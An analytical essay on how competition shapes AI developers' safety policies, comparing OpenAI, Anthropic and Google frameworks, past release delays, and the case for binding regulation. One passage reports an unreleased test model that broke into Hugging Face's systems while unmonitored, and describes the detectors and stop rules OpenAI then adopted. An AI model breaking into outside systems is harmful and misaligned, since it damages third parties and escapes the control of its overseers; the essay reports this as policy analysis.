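*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that competitive pressure to release models before adequate testing makes every other AI risk worse. The best-documented example is from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing and attributed the change to competition. Some testers had less than a week with a model called o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of them said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities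 were discovered only after two months.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which defends shorter testing but does not deny it. Four days after the report, it published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In it, OpenAI explained that it was releasing better models more often and so needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks. Automated tests can save a lot of time when checking for dangers people have already anticipated, but they are less likely to reveal the kind of ability that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

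### What company safety policies say about competitors

The same framework contains the argument. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, and it promises to announce the change, to make it only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and to stay "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

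OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's promise to make a public announcement covers only formal changes to its requirements, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary release decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, dropping a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the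 pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. The change affects the stricter safeguards that future models may need. Anthropic now recommends these safeguards for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt them alone. Its remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

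| Anthropic's competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, as long as it has a significant lead |
| All those with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
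| Some are close behind and careless | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

People use the "someone else" argument in the situation shown in the last row. Anthropic's promises are firmest when it is well ahead or its competitors are equally careful, which is when keeping them would disadvantage it least.

Google considers competitors' models when it estimates how much risk its own would add. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It applies this reasoning to the risk that people will misuse a released model. For models that can speed up AI research, Google does not list competitors' models among the considerations for release, although it may compare its protection against theft with its competitors'.

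### How standards could slip

Google's reasoning is sound for a single release. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict rules on another model will stop few of them. But each release adds to the baseline risk against which companies judge the next one. Suppose companies accept any release that adds no more than 10 per cent to the existing risk. (The figure is invented, and no company has published such a rule.) After eight releases that each add 10 per cent, the total risk has more than doubled, though every company can truthfully say that it added little.

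OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer keeps its safeguards from disappearing entirely, but requires them to be only slightly stronger than the worst company's. Companies may also misjudge each other. Suppose two companies start with safeguards of strength 100. Each in turn underestimates the other's by 10 per cent and sets its own one point above that estimate. The first company drops to 91, the second to about 83, and the first again to about 76, while each believes it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's conditions would help prevent this if it actually confirmed the facts and published its reasons.

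The companies' reasoning is also much weaker for a model that might act against its makers' wishes, because a second careless developer adds a second chance of disaster. Google's policy partly reflects this difference. OpenAI's clause, however, covers all the dangers the framework tracks, including AI that improves itself, so only the condition about overall risk prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards against that danger too.

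### What happened when companies held models back

The companies claim that a company that holds back alone will not stop the technology from arriving and will lose its influence. The record supports the first claim better than the second.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Two graduates of Brown University published their own copy that August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers nine months to study smaller versions but did not stop others from building and sharing the technology.

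Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the model was no longer as far ahead of what the public already had. Holding Claude back may have delayed the chatbot race by a few months, and it probably kept Anthropic from becoming a household name first. Anthropic still stayed at the frontier and was leading the commercial race by September 2026.

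Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similar jump in hacking skill the same month. OpenAI then faced the same decision with its next model, Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow work on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI was dealing with another unreleased model that, during testing, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

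OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began running detectors on its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and told staff to stop any suspicious activity that they could not explain within 30 minutes. OpenAI admitted that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays", but did not mention competitors as a reason to do less.

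After several weeks of delays, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, the first model it had placed at that level. In late September, OpenAI withheld an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Competitors kept releasing models during these months, but they did not simply race ahead, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model. The Hugging Face break-in had frightened the whole industry, so OpenAI's example can't fully explain this restraint. OpenAI stayed in the leading group despite the delays. All of these delays lasted only weeks or months, so they can't show whether a company could hold back for years and keep its influence.

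### Why a common rule works better at home

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work on the same chips. If the law required every developer to monitor, all of them would need the extra computing and none would fall behind because of it. A rule against releasing untested models would make premise 1 false, because the competitor could not lawfully release its model early either.

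Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by AI developers along with government measures that "shift incentives". Companies that agreed among themselves to delay products could break competition law, but a government can order the delay. Anyone who says that only competition prevents more testing should therefore support a rule that binds every competitor. Opposing such a rule is good evidence that competition was not the real reason.

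Existing laws only partly restrain such releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risks are above acceptable levels, but OpenAI largely decides what is acceptable. Karpf compares unenforced monitoring to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. Liability would make a careless launch expensive even for the company that launched first, though it works poorly for disasters whose damages exceed what the company could pay.

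A government can inspect and fine the companies in its territory and apply the same rule to foreign companies that sell there, whereas no court can do this to two rival states. But an American rule would not bind a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States, and it would be hard to stop Americans from downloading the developer's model.

A company may oppose a proposed testing rule by citing competition with China instead of lost business. It then has to show that launching later would weaken its own country, which is hard to do for a delay of a few weeks because the company can keep training and using its models in the meantime. But for the same reason, a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped the model that broke into Hugging Face, which was still in testing.
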